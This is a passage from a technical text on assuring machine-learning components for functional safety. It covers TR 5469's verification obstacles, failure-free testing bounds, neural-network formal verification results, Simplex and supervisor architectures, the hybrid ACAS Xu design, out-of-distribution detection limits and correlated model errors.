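### Five obstacles to verification

Clause 9.2 of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, lists five reasons why models trained on data are hard to verify. They explain why the usual ways of showing that a model has a required property stop working, but they don't show that the model lacks it.

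The training data take the place of a specification, so a tester who finds that the network ignores a man on a ladder has no document that settles whether this is an error. TR 5469 adds that a vague specification can undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety, because the specification determines what counts as the safety function.

Developers also cannot separate one behaviour from the rest, as in the earlier example of the crouching workers. Each time they add images to deal with one risk, they therefore have to recheck their results for all the others.

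Weak test coverage, also described earlier, is another obstacle. Testers could try to make up for it by running many more tests, but they need the correct answer for every test case. According to TR 5469, it is infeasible to prepare enough test cases with correct answers to test all outcomes within a development cycle.

The fourth obstacle is apparent unpredictability. A trained network with fixed parameters is normally deterministic, yet small changes to an image can produce a very different answer. Attackers can compute changes that people do not notice, and researchers have produced the same effect with stickers on physical objects. TR 5469 warns that sensor noise and hardware faults may also shift a model's output. A correct answer for one image is therefore weak evidence that the network will answer correctly for a nearly identical one.

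Drift can invalidate evidence that was sound when engineers collected it. In data drift, the inputs come to differ from the training data, for example because a technician fits a new sensor with a different bias voltage or the light changes with the seasons. In concept drift, the correct answer changes even if the inputs look the same. TR 5469 gives the example of a model that uses distance measurements to determine how close an operator may safely come to a machine. If the factory later runs the machine faster, the safe distance grows, but the model still applies the old one.

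Engineers can retrain a model that has drifted, but they then need to know when it is safe to install the update and how to detect an update that has failed. Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs during operation help mitigate the risk, but they also have limits.

These obstacles do not by themselves put a technique in Class III. Clause 9 is about Class II, and it suggests remedies, which are mostly questions about the data: whether the data set covers every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis, whether the test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk, whether the test data are numerous and diverse enough, and whether the results stay stable under variations a person would consider irrelevant. A team that answers these questions well has probably built a better detector, but TR 5469 acknowledges that even a well-designed data set does not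 guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour. The remedies provide indirect evidence about the model, and somebody still has to connect that evidence to a failure rate.

### How much failure-free testing is enough

Statistical testing avoids several of these obstacles because testers do not have to read the model's parameters or separate its behaviours. They present the function with $n$ independent demands and count the failures.

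As before, a function that fails with probability $p$ on each demand passes all $n$ with probability $(1-p)^n$. To reject a failure probability of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, testers need a series so long that such a function would survive it at most one time in twenty:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For a function that runs continuously and fails at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of running for $T$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda T}$, and the same reasoning gives $T \ge 3/\lambda$. The table uses both formulas with the upper limit of each SIL band, which is the easiest value to demonstrate.

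| Level | Failure-free demands | Failure-free hours | The same in years, for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | about 30 | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 |
| SIL 2 | about 300 | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 |
| SIL 3 | about 3,000 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | about 30,000 | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 |

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, also give 3 × 10⁸ hours for SIL 4, but they give 3 × 10⁶ hours for SIL 1, which corresponds to the strict end of the SIL 1 band. They note that so many hours are hard to accumulate in practice and conclude that assessors have to analyse the model itself.

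The table assumes that no failures occur during testing. If one failure occurs and the testers keep it in the record, they need about $4.7/p$ demands instead of $3/p$. If the developers retrain the network to remove the failure, the count restarts at zero because the earlier results belong to a different network.

A thousand robot cells running in parallel would accumulate 3 × 10⁷ hours in three and a half years, which is expensive but conceivable. The hours have to be independent, though, and a thousand cameras watching the same few workers in the same uniforms supply much less information than the same number of independent hours would.

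The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, made it well known. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatality per 100 million miles, so to show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse, a developer needs about 300 million miles without a fatality. A large fleet can cover that distance, but if it does so in ordinary service, passengers and pedestrians bear the risk while the developer gathers the evidence.

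### Ultra-high reliability

The problem is older than machine learning. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

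The usual practice of repeatedly testing and repairing a program does not help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement from an experiment in which researchers removed faults from six programs one by one. One program would have reached the target after its 23rd repair, but finding the 23rd fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures, and removing one improves the program very little. In their data from a command and control system, total test time at the 40th failure was 22 times the program's estimated mean time to failure. By the 130th failure, it was about 70 times. A repair can also introduce a new fault,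 and the only way they see to gain confidence that it has not is another long run without failures.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that targets such as 10⁻⁹ per hour are meaningful. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets this target over a 30-year life still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. In their view, combining test results with evidence about the design and the development process raises the level of reliability that engineers can justify, but not by enough. They concluded that "no solution exists, at present" for complex software, which was a claim about what anybody could show in 1993 and not about what software can achieve.

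Butler and Finelli identify an exception for systems that rarely receive an input but can be tested quickly. A system that receives one input a month, and that testers can exercise in a tenth of a second, would need 16 days of testing to reach the same target. They add that slow systems usually take longer to test, and that checking each answer also takes time. The exception still matters for functional safety, where an emergency shutdown may receive one demand a year. An ordinary project can run three thousand simulated demands, but the hourly figures still apply to a person detector that works all day.

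IEC 61508 acknowledges this difficulty but does not resolve it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 of the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for software validation at SIL 4, while Part 7 acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. For conventional software, engineers supplement testing with the industrial experience described earlier. Trained networks largely lack such a record, so the same amount of testing leaves more of the required reliability without supporting evidence.

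### When tests do not resemble use

All these calculations assume that testers draw their demands from the same mixture of situations that the function will meet in use. The failure probability $p$ is an average over that mixture:

$$p = \sum_s P(s)\,q(s),$$

where $P(s)$ is how often situation $s$ occurs and $q(s)$ is the chance of failure in it.

Suppose the detector misses every worker in a reflective coat and nobody else, and such coats appear in one entry out of 100,000 during the tests. The average failure probability is then 10⁻⁵ per entry, and the detector has a 97% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the factory then issues reflective coats to the night shift, so that one entry in fifty involves such a coat, the failure probability rises to 0.02. This is 2,000 times as high, although the detector has not changed.

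If no situation is more than $r$ times as common in use as it was in the tests, the failure probability in use is at most $r \times p$, where $p$ is the failure probability under the test conditions. An engineer who can justify a value for $r$ can therefore tolerate some difference between the tests and actual use. But if a situation never occurred in the tests, no finite $r$ exists and the tests put no limit on how badly the function performs there, so knowing which situations the test cases represent matters more than how many there are.

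Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that engineers could not test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to describe the stress an environment places on software. Machine learning makes this harder, since the relevant features of an environment may include details such as the texture of a coat. Adler and Klaes point out that engineers can hardly foresee and test all the relevant conditions when they do not know or constrain the operating context.

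Braband and Schäbe suggest treating the model's errors statistically and giving them a share of the permitted rate of dangerous random failures. They illustrate this with a classifier that sorts objects by a single measurement. The measurement follows a known normal distribution in each group, so the error rates can be calculated from a formula. They call the example academic because it assumes that the distribution is known. For a camera in an open doorway, the distribution is not known. The proposal works for models with a few well-understood inputs, but applying it to the person detector would first require the missing description of the environment.

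Simulation does not remove the assumption either. A thousand computers, each running a simulated cell at ten times real speed, would get through 3,400 years in about four months. The result applies to the factory only if the simulated workers, coats and lighting are realistic in the respects that affect the network. TR 5469 therefore calls for evidence that a simulator renders scenes realistically before anybody uses it to justify a perception function, so engineers who switch to simulation have a second claim to demonstrate.

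### What a formal proof establishes

Formal verification is the main response to these limits because it doesn't rely on a sample of inputs. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output satisfies a stated condition for every input in a stated set, including those nobody has tried. If the condition is false, the verifier may find an input that violates it.

A tiny example shows how the leading tools work. Many networks consist mostly of ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive number and turn a negative one into zero. Take

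$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1), \qquad 0 \le x \le 2,$$

and suppose the property is that $y$ never falls below zero. The first term lies between 0 and 2, and the second between 0 and 1, so a quick calculation puts $y$ between −1 and 2. The −1 is a false alarm. It comes from combining the smallest value of the first term, at $x = 0$, with the largest value of the second, at $x = 2$.

The verifier therefore splits the range at $x = 1$. Below 1, the second term is zero and $y$ cannot be negative. Above 1, the first term is at least 1 and the second is at most 1, so $y$ cannot be negative there either. The two cases together prove the property for infinitely many inputs.

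Splitting can make verification slow because each split can double the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLU neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of neurons that are on and off. Good verifiers rule out most of these in large groups, but probably no method is fast for every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that shows why. Its designer translated logical puzzles called 3-SAT into small networks, so that an input with a certain output exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. This limit applies to the worst case, and four tools solved all 100 of these test problems, which had up to 100 variables.

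For image networks, the usual property is local robustness. Given one image $x$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, it requires the network to assign the same class $c$ to every image $x'$ whose pixels all lie within $\varepsilon$ of the original:

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad c(x') = c(x).$$

A typical $\varepsilon$ is 1/255, a single step of brightness in an ordinary digital image. A proof of this property rules out certain attacks and some effects of sensor noise. It does not establish that the network recognises pedestrians. If the network mistakes the pedestrian in the original photograph for a lamp post, the proof shows only that it will make the same mistake on all the neighbouring images. And if the pedestrian takes one step or puts on a hat, many pixels change by far more than 1/255, so the proof does not cover the new image.

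Proving that a network detects every pedestrian would require a definition of the set of all images that contain one. Nobody has such a definition, which is why a network is trained for the task. Without this specification, testing is difficult and proof is limited, even with a faster verifier.

Researchers have tried to make the changes they test more realistic. One set of problems described by Ladner and colleagues covers camera movements in a room. The best tools settled 99 of its 100 queries, but the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set replaces the camera with a second network, which draws pictures of a vehicle from five numbers, including its distance, so a verifier can search five dimensions instead of thousands of pixels. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 queries and found the property false in 12 of them. A proof of this kind holds only for pictures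 that the second network can draw, so engineers would have to show that these include the vehicles on a real road.

### Where proof works

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. A well-known set of verification problems uses 45 small networks that issue its turn advisories. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, and five outputs, the smallest of which determines the advice. Researchers have written ten properties for these networks. The inputs are physical quantities with known ranges, so an engineer can write a rule such as "never report that all is clear when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching" as a set of inequalities, but there is no comparable set that describes a pedestrian.

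Checking the ten properties on the relevant networks takes 186 queries. When researchers first ran these queries, answers took from seconds to days, and some computations never finished. The 2026 competition limited each query to 116 seconds, and three tools settled all 186. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a violation in the other 47.

The violations are as informative as the proofs, because each gives engineers an input that shows the property is false rather than merely unproven. They can then repair the network or, as one hybrid design does, combine it with a conventional component. Even 186 proofs would show only that the networks satisfy ten rules, provided that the sensors report the other aircraft correctly. Somebody would still have to argue that those rules are enough to prevent collisions.

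Results on larger networks are improving. The most successful tool in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. It also won the 2025 round, settling 2,575 queries, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The two sets of queries differ, so the increase does not measure progress directly. Size alone is not a barrier, since the 2026 winner settled all 18 queries about an image network with 138 million parameters. Some of those queries involved changes to only a few pixels.

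The closest match to the person detector is a reduced version of YOLO, a family of networks that locate objects in images, which works on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property is that at least one of the network's detection boxes still finds the same object after any small change to the image. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases and left six open. It settled only 38 of 60 queries on six image classifiers whose developers had trained them to be easy to verify, although the organisers had deliberately included hard queries. In a larger trial on the same six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 queries were still open after 1,000 seconds each.

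Training for verifiability also reduces accuracy. One of those classifiers, built for changes of up to 8/255, was right on 57% of its test images. The verifier could prove that small changes would not alter those correct answers for only 35% of all the test images.

An engineer who relies on a proof also relies on the verifier that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. An early prototype gave 955 such answers and the winner gave one. On a set of 200 queries about small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, and the winner reported proofs for 123. Under the competition rules, a proof counts unless another tool produces a counterexample. The designers of this set had removed most of the queries that have counterexamples, and they warn that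 the set may therefore fail to reveal faulty tools. ACT's 200 proofs may all be correct, but its score does not establish that.

Whether a property holds can also depend on the computer that runs the network. In 2025 the organisers found that rounding could make the same input produce different outputs on different hardware, so a violation on one machine was not a violation on another. A safety argument would need either a margin large enough to absorb such differences or a proof that accounts for the exact arithmetic of the installed device.

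Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) traces much of the difficulty to operations that multiply quantities computed from the input, and notes that faster approximations often lead to false alarms. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten fragments. This limit does not apply to a verifier that examines the model's internal structure.

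Those other methods have made little progress so far. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a proof at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The proof covers one behaviour, closing quotation marks, in a specially constructed version of the model and for a declared set of prompts. The paper also records a counterexample from outside that set.

These limits may not last. Vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, settled 3,108 queries with no answers marked as incorrect, and its two developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. If competitive verifiers take months to build instead of years, a finding that no tool can handle a certain network may soon be out of date. Better tools will not solve the separate problem of defining what counts as a pedestrian.

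### A test for "out of reach for now"

A property cannot currently be shown to hold if every known method of showing it fails for a reason that more money would not fix. A team can check this in six steps.

1. Write the property as a claim that somebody could refute, with a set of situations, a required behaviour and a permitted failure rate. If nobody can describe the situations, try a narrower operating domain before going further.
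2. Try to break it. If a counterexample or a measured failure rate refutes the claim, the technique lacks the property, and the team should repair the technique or exclude it.
3. Go through the known methods, including reasoning from the design, statistical testing, formal proof and combinations of these. For each one, write down how much work it needs and which assumption it depends on.
4. Imagine a budget a hundred times as large. If that would produce a finished demonstration while the result is still useful, the obstacle is cost.
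5. Ask whether a simpler design would make the property easier to show. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that formal verification is tractable only for systems that engineers have designed with it in mind. A network with five physical inputs may be able to do the job of one that takes in a whole image.
6. Record the date, and the result that would change the answer.

For the person detector at SIL 2, statistical testing needs about 3 million failure-free hours, which a hundred test cells could supply in three and a half years, given the budget. Those hours are valid evidence only if the people in the tests represent the people who will walk in. In a factory open to visitors and delivery drivers, the required property cannot be shown to hold, because nobody can list the relevant differences between the people who might enter. More hours would not fix this, and a formal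 proof would cover only small changes to known images.

In a closed cell with constant lighting, where twelve trained employees all wear the same marked vest, the team may be able to describe the situations the network will face well enough to sample them. The team could then assure the same network, though with a lot of work, for as long as the factory can enforce those conditions.

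## When engineering mitigations are not enough

In a factory open to visitors, nobody can show that the camera network will detect everyone who steps into the robot cell. This justifies excluding the network only if no known mitigation closes the gap, and engineers have long built dependable systems from parts they did not fully trust. Clause 10 of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, recommends an architecture that can tolerate a failure over efforts to improve the AI alone.

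### What makes a mitigation suitable

A mitigation can support a safety claim if it meets five conditions, each of which engineers can check:

1. It addresses the failure in question. A second computer with the same network protects against a broken processor but does nothing for a worker whom the network misses.
2. It acts in time. If the opening is one metre from the arm's reach and a worker walks at 1.6 metres per second, everything from the first image to the stopped arm has to happen within about 0.6 seconds. A monitor that compares ten images taken a tenth of a second apart is too slow.
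3. It leads to a safe state that the equipment can still reach from its present condition.
4. It does not fail together with the technique.
5. Engineers can assure it to the level they claim for it. If the safety argument credits it with a risk reduction factor of 100, they need evidence for that factor.

Let $c$ be the share of the technique's dangerous failures that the mitigation addresses, and $q$ the probability that it doesn't work when one of them occurs. The share of failures that still get through is

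$$1 - c\,(1 - q).$$

With $c = 0.9$ and $q = 0.001$, about 10% of failures get through, so the mitigation reduces the risk by a factor of about 10. Making it more reliable would hardly help, because it would still not address that 10%. The value of $q$ must also be the mitigation's failure rate when the technique has already failed. Fog that blinds the main camera probably blinds the back-up camera too, so the back-up's average failure rate is too low to use as $q$.

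### A back-up with a switch

In the simplest of the three architectures in clause 10.2, a monitor watches the AI technique and switches to a back-up when the technique is about to do something unsafe. The back-up uses no AI and may perform worse. It can be another controller or what TR 5469 calls a null action, such as cutting the power.

An early version of this pattern is Simplex, an architecture that the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Sha (2001) set out the idea behind it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Simplex has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, and a simple controller that engineers can verify. In each cycle, the system works as follows:

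1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. A decision module predicts the state the equipment would be in after the command.
3. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, the equipment carries out the command.
4. Otherwise the module rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

The module does not need to check whether the command is a good one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with two programs that sort a list, a fast one that is unverified and a slow one that is proven correct. A small verified component lets the fast program only rearrange the list, not add or delete items, and then checks that the items are in order. If the answer is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and it would still be correct if a person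 did the fast program's job by hand.

This works because checking a list is much easier than sorting one. The system must also prevent the unverified part from corrupting the verified parts, and guarantee that the back-up always has time to run. Sha lists both among the properties engineers should verify, along with the correct operation of the simple part despite faults elsewhere.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal controller ran new, complex software, while its secondary controller used Boeing 747 control laws that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

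### A supervisor that sets limits

A supervisor lets the AI technique keep control but confines its outputs to a safe range. TR 5469 also calls this architecture a "safety cage". A fixed limit on each output is enough for some equipment, such as a heater that can never exceed a certain power. It is usually not enough for a moving arm, which does not stop instantly on command.

Control engineers deal with this delay through barrier functions. Suppose the arm must never cross a line on the floor. Let $d$ be its distance from the line, $v$ its speed towards it and $a$ its braking deceleration, and define

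$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

As long as $h$ is zero or more, full braking will stop the arm before the line. During full braking, $d$ shrinks at rate $v$ and $v$ shrinks at rate $a$, so

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v + \frac{v}{a}\,a = 0.$$

If $h$ is non-negative when the brakes engage, it stays non-negative until the arm stops. The network may command any movement until $h$ is about to fall below zero, when the supervisor brakes. Engineers can prove that this works without knowing anything about the network.

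The proof depends on how quickly the supervisor reacts. In the earlier example, with $a = 5$ and $v = 2$, the arm needed 0.4 metres to stop. If the supervisor checks only every 0.1 seconds, the network might accelerate the arm at 5 metres per second squared between two checks. The arm would travel 0.225 metres, reach 2.5 metres per second and need another 0.625 metres to stop. The supervisor therefore has to intervene at 0.85 metres, more than twice the original 0.4 metres.

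TR 5469 warns that the safe regions engineers calculate this way are typically conservative. It suggests using barrier functions to decide when to switch to a conventional controller, an approach that combines the supervisor with a back-up.

### Redundant models

Several models can do the same job and vote on the result. In their slides on the report, Egawa and Mariani present this option for cases where engineers know neither a safe back-up nor safe limits. In these cases, which are the hardest, the system has no verified safeguard if the models' result is wrong.

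The safety of a system that combines several object detectors depends heavily on its voting rule. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes three such rules. An affirmative vote accepts an object if any detector reports it, a consensus vote if at least half do, and a unanimous vote only if all do. The affirmative rule is the safest for a protective stop because a worker is in danger only if every detector misses him, but it also passes on every detector's false alarms.

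TR 5469 recommends combining redundancy with diversity. Developers can use different teams, labelling rules, training data, problem formulations, sensors or types of AI, in the hope that the models will make different mistakes.

### A success: the hybrid ACAS Xu design

The networks in ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system from the verification problems, imitate a set of lookup tables. For each situation, the tables give one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The tables take up about 4 gigabytes, but a current flight management computer may have only 512 megabytes of memory. Neural networks can compress the tables, but they sometimes give wrong advice. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) found simulated encounters in which early networks of this kind, used alone, led to collisions.

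Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, kept the part of the table that the network could not replace. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained networks on the whole table. Memorising the training data is normally a fault, but here it was the aim.
2. They divided the possible situations into boxes with table entries at the corners. To keep the number manageable, they fixed both aircraft's speeds, which left three variables and 304,000 boxes.
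3. For each box $B$, verification tools checked that every piece of advice the network could give inside the box was among those the table gives there:

$$\text{advice}_{\text{network}}(B) \subseteq \text{advice}_{\text{table}}(B).$$

4. They stored the table entries for every box that failed the check.
5. In flight, a small module looks up whether the current situation lies in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table, and otherwise it uses the network.

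A fast tool handled the easy boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower tools needed two to three days for the rest. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), the stored extracts for the two best networks took up only 162 and 39 kilobytes, compared with 122 and 218 megabytes for the networks themselves.

Christensen and colleagues, mostly at the German Aerospace Center, rebuilt the design for simplified open-source versions of the system and published the code. They compared the networks with the table at every grid point, about 2 million for horizontal advice and 36 million for vertical advice. On average, the networks were right at 99.65% of the horizontal points and 97.77% of the vertical ones, and a stored table supplies the correct advice at the rest. The horizontal system is 4.8 megabytes and the vertical one is 223 megabytes.

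The design meets all five conditions for the failure it addresses, a network whose output differs from the table. The lookup takes microseconds in a system that updates once a second. The stored advice comes from the table that defines correct behaviour, so it cannot share the network's errors. Engineers can verify a lookup with ordinary methods. The networks' accuracy affects only how much memory the system needs, and Christensen and colleagues point out that even a poor network would be acceptable with a larger table of stored advice.

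Their guarantee holds only at the grid points, and the system rounds every real situation to the nearest one. The original tables interpolate between points, so the system and the tables may give different advice there. The simplified horizontal system also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, whereas the real standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. A version for the full standard would have up to about 10,000 times as many grid points per network. If the sensors report the wrong position for the other aircraft, both the network and the table will give advice based on that wrong position.

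Few other AI applications could copy the design. Pagetti (2022), one of its developers, called ACAS Xu the "simplest situation" because engineers can compare the network with a golden truth. No table lists the correct answer for every image of a robot cell, and if one existed, the network would be needed only to save memory.

### No safe state within reach

The robot arm is an unusually easy case because it can stop almost anywhere, whereas an aircraft falls if its controller is switched off. Lal, McKinnis and colleagues designed a switch between a neural network and a classical controller for an aircraft. The classical controller has a known zone in which the aircraft never stalls, accelerates too hard or overloads its structure. The switch lets the network fly for as long as possible while ensuring that the aircraft can always return to that zone within a fixed time.

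The design depends on engineers calculating the safe zone in advance. In NASA's experiments with the modified F-15, the network was meant to help after some control surfaces had stopped working. A classical controller tuned for an intact aircraft may have no safe zone in that condition, or nobody may have calculated it. If engineers chose the AI technique because no conventional controller could cope with certain conditions, they cannot use a conventional controller as its back-up in those conditions.

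A safe state can also exist but be out of reach by the time the monitor reacts. TR 5469 therefore requires a monitor to recognise danger and to switch while the back-up can still prevent the harm despite the system's inertia. In the earlier example, the monitor has to react when the arm is 0.85 metres from the line. If it reacted at 0.3 metres, the arm would cross the line before reaching the safe state.

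Designers sometimes treat handing control to a person as the safe state, as when a car returns control to its driver, but this requires evidence that people can take over in time.

### A limiter that does the whole job

Suppose engineers put a supervisor around the network that decides when to stop the arm. They want the arm to keep running when a sheet of cardboard drifts through the opening, which a scanner alone cannot allow. The supervisor must be safe even if the network is wrong, and the scanner is its only other source of information. It must therefore stop the arm whenever the scanner detects something in the opening, whatever the network's output. When the scanner detects nothing, the network has no reason to stop the arm. The cell behaves exactly as it did with the scanner alone, so the camera adds cost without any benefit.

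TR 5469 describes how simple limits can restrict a model so much that its behaviour "mimics the limiter itself". A supervisor is useful only when many outputs are safe and the AI technique can look for the best of them. A path planner can choose from thousands of paths that avoid the line on the floor. But a protective stop has only two outputs, and when a person is in the cell only one of them is safe.

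Safety measures can reduce output even with a path planner. The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS developed a safety architecture for the technology company Hitachi, based on the patterns in TR 5469. Its *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated robot arm, trained by trial and error, had to move a workpiece without hitting a worker who entered its workspace. Across 10,000 scenarios, every protective measure made the arm safer, and all of them together worked better than any one alone. But the arm completed fewer tasks, because the safeguards sometimes intervened when it would have finished safely without them. Fraunhofer IKS considered the lost productivity acceptable.

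The improvement is encouraging, but 10,000 scenarios are too few to support a claim that failure is very unlikely. Even if none had failed, the most we could conclude from the formula for failure-free tests is that the failure probability is below about 3 in 10,000 per scenario, and only for workers who behave like the simulated ones.

### A monitor that needs the same perception

Some outputs, such as a sorted list, are easier to check than to produce, but checking that a robot cell is empty is as hard as detecting a person in it. When the network misses a worker, it outputs "empty cell", which is correct most of the day, so the error can't be seen from the output alone. A monitor could catch the error only by detecting the worker independently, and a monitor that could do this reliably should stop the arm in place of the network.

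Barrier functions have the same difficulty when people are involved. The line on the floor doesn't move, so the supervisor always has the correct $d$. If $d$ is the distance to a worker, a sensor has to measure it, and the proof depends on the accuracy of that measurement.

Some checks need less perception than the task they monitor. If a detector tracks a person walking towards the arm and loses her from one image to the next, a simple rule can raise an alarm, because a person can't disappear in a tenth of a second. The rule catches workers the detector loses track of but not those it never detected, so a large part of the $1 - c$ remains.

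TR 5469 also allows the monitor to be an AI technique, for example a smaller network that predicts how far to trust the main one. The safety argument then depends on the smaller network, which is part of the safety-related system at Level A2 and must itself be Class I or II. A model can also output a confidence score, but TR 5469 cautions that classifiers often fail silently, giving a wrong answer with high confidence.

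### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A more limited monitor checks only whether an input is unlike the network's training data, and stops the arm if it is. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. It addresses only one kind of failure, because a network can also be wrong about a familiar image, but it seems to require less perception than finding the worker.

In theory, even detecting unfamiliar inputs is impossible without further assumptions. The developers have samples of familiar inputs and, by definition, none of the unfamiliar ones. Suppose their images show workers in grey, blue and green. These images fit both a factory where workers in orange are familiar and one where they are not, so no procedure can draw the right boundary in both cases from the images alone. Fang and colleagues proved several such impossibility results in 2022. The extended version, *On the Learnability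 of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), shows that the conditions for success can be demanding. In one setting, learning works only if the procedure can choose from every possible detector, except perhaps the one that rejects everything.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examines which assumptions would help. It distinguishes two kinds of success. In the weaker kind, the procedure eventually collects enough samples, but nobody can state the number beforehand. In the stronger kind, a number fixed in advance is enough for every case that meets the assumptions.

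| What developers may assume | Learnable with enough samples? | Learnable with a number fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap | No | No |
| A known minimum distance separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
| They never overlap, and the probabilities of one group vary smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a limited size |
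| They never overlap, and the familiar region has no dents or holes | No, with two or more input dimensions | No |

Without the last column, no amount of data justifies an engineer's claim of risk reduction. The assumption of a minimum distance is also hardest to defend in the cases that matter most, such as when a worker in a grey coat stands in front of a grey wall and the image is almost the same as that of an empty cell.

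Even a suitable assumption may require too many samples. Dividing each of five inputs into ten steps gives 100,000 cells, which engineers can feasibly cover. A black-and-white image of 52 by 52 pixels has 2,704 inputs, so the same approach would give 10²⁷⁰⁴ cells. Real images occupy only a tiny part of that space, and a network can translate them into a form in which the groups are further apart. Engineers then have to show that the translation also keeps unfamiliar images apart.

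In practice these detectors work better than the theory suggests. Garov and Chaudhuri report reasonable performance on several benchmarks and suggest that real data and the benchmarks may have helpful properties that the theorems do not assume. This is encouraging for products where a missed case is only a nuisance, but for a safety function someone would have to show that data from the factory has the same properties.

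Benchmark scores can also obscure how often the monitor raises false alarms. Researchers commonly set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass and the other 5% raise an alarm. At ten images a second, the arm would stop every two seconds on average. The factory would have to raise the threshold, and the monitor would then miss more unfamiliar images.

A monitor may itself lose accuracy on unfamiliar data. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained detectors to find statements that two language models had both wrongly accepted as true. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a wrongly accepted statement as more suspicious than a correctly accepted one, with guessing scoring 0.5. The best reached 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on, but scores dropped to between 0.64 and 0.66 on new datasets. Spotting an unusual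 image is a different task, but a safety monitor for either task has to work on data its developers did not have.

### Models that err together

Redundancy works well against random hardware failures such as a stuck relay. In the 1970s and 1980s, many engineers hoped that failures in programs written by separate teams would be independent in the same way. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program from one specification, without discussing it with each other. Each version then ran on the same million random test cases.

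Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with roughly 125 expected if their failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. One program written in Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one written in California failed on all of the same inputs. By chance, the two would have been expected to fail together less than once in the whole experiment.

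Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' knowledge. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson suspected that different people make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder. They cautioned that their result applied to one small program, and that it showed redundancy to be less effective than the assumption of independence predicts, but not useless.

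A formula given by Gorbett and colleagues shows how much less. If two models err with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they err together with probability

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

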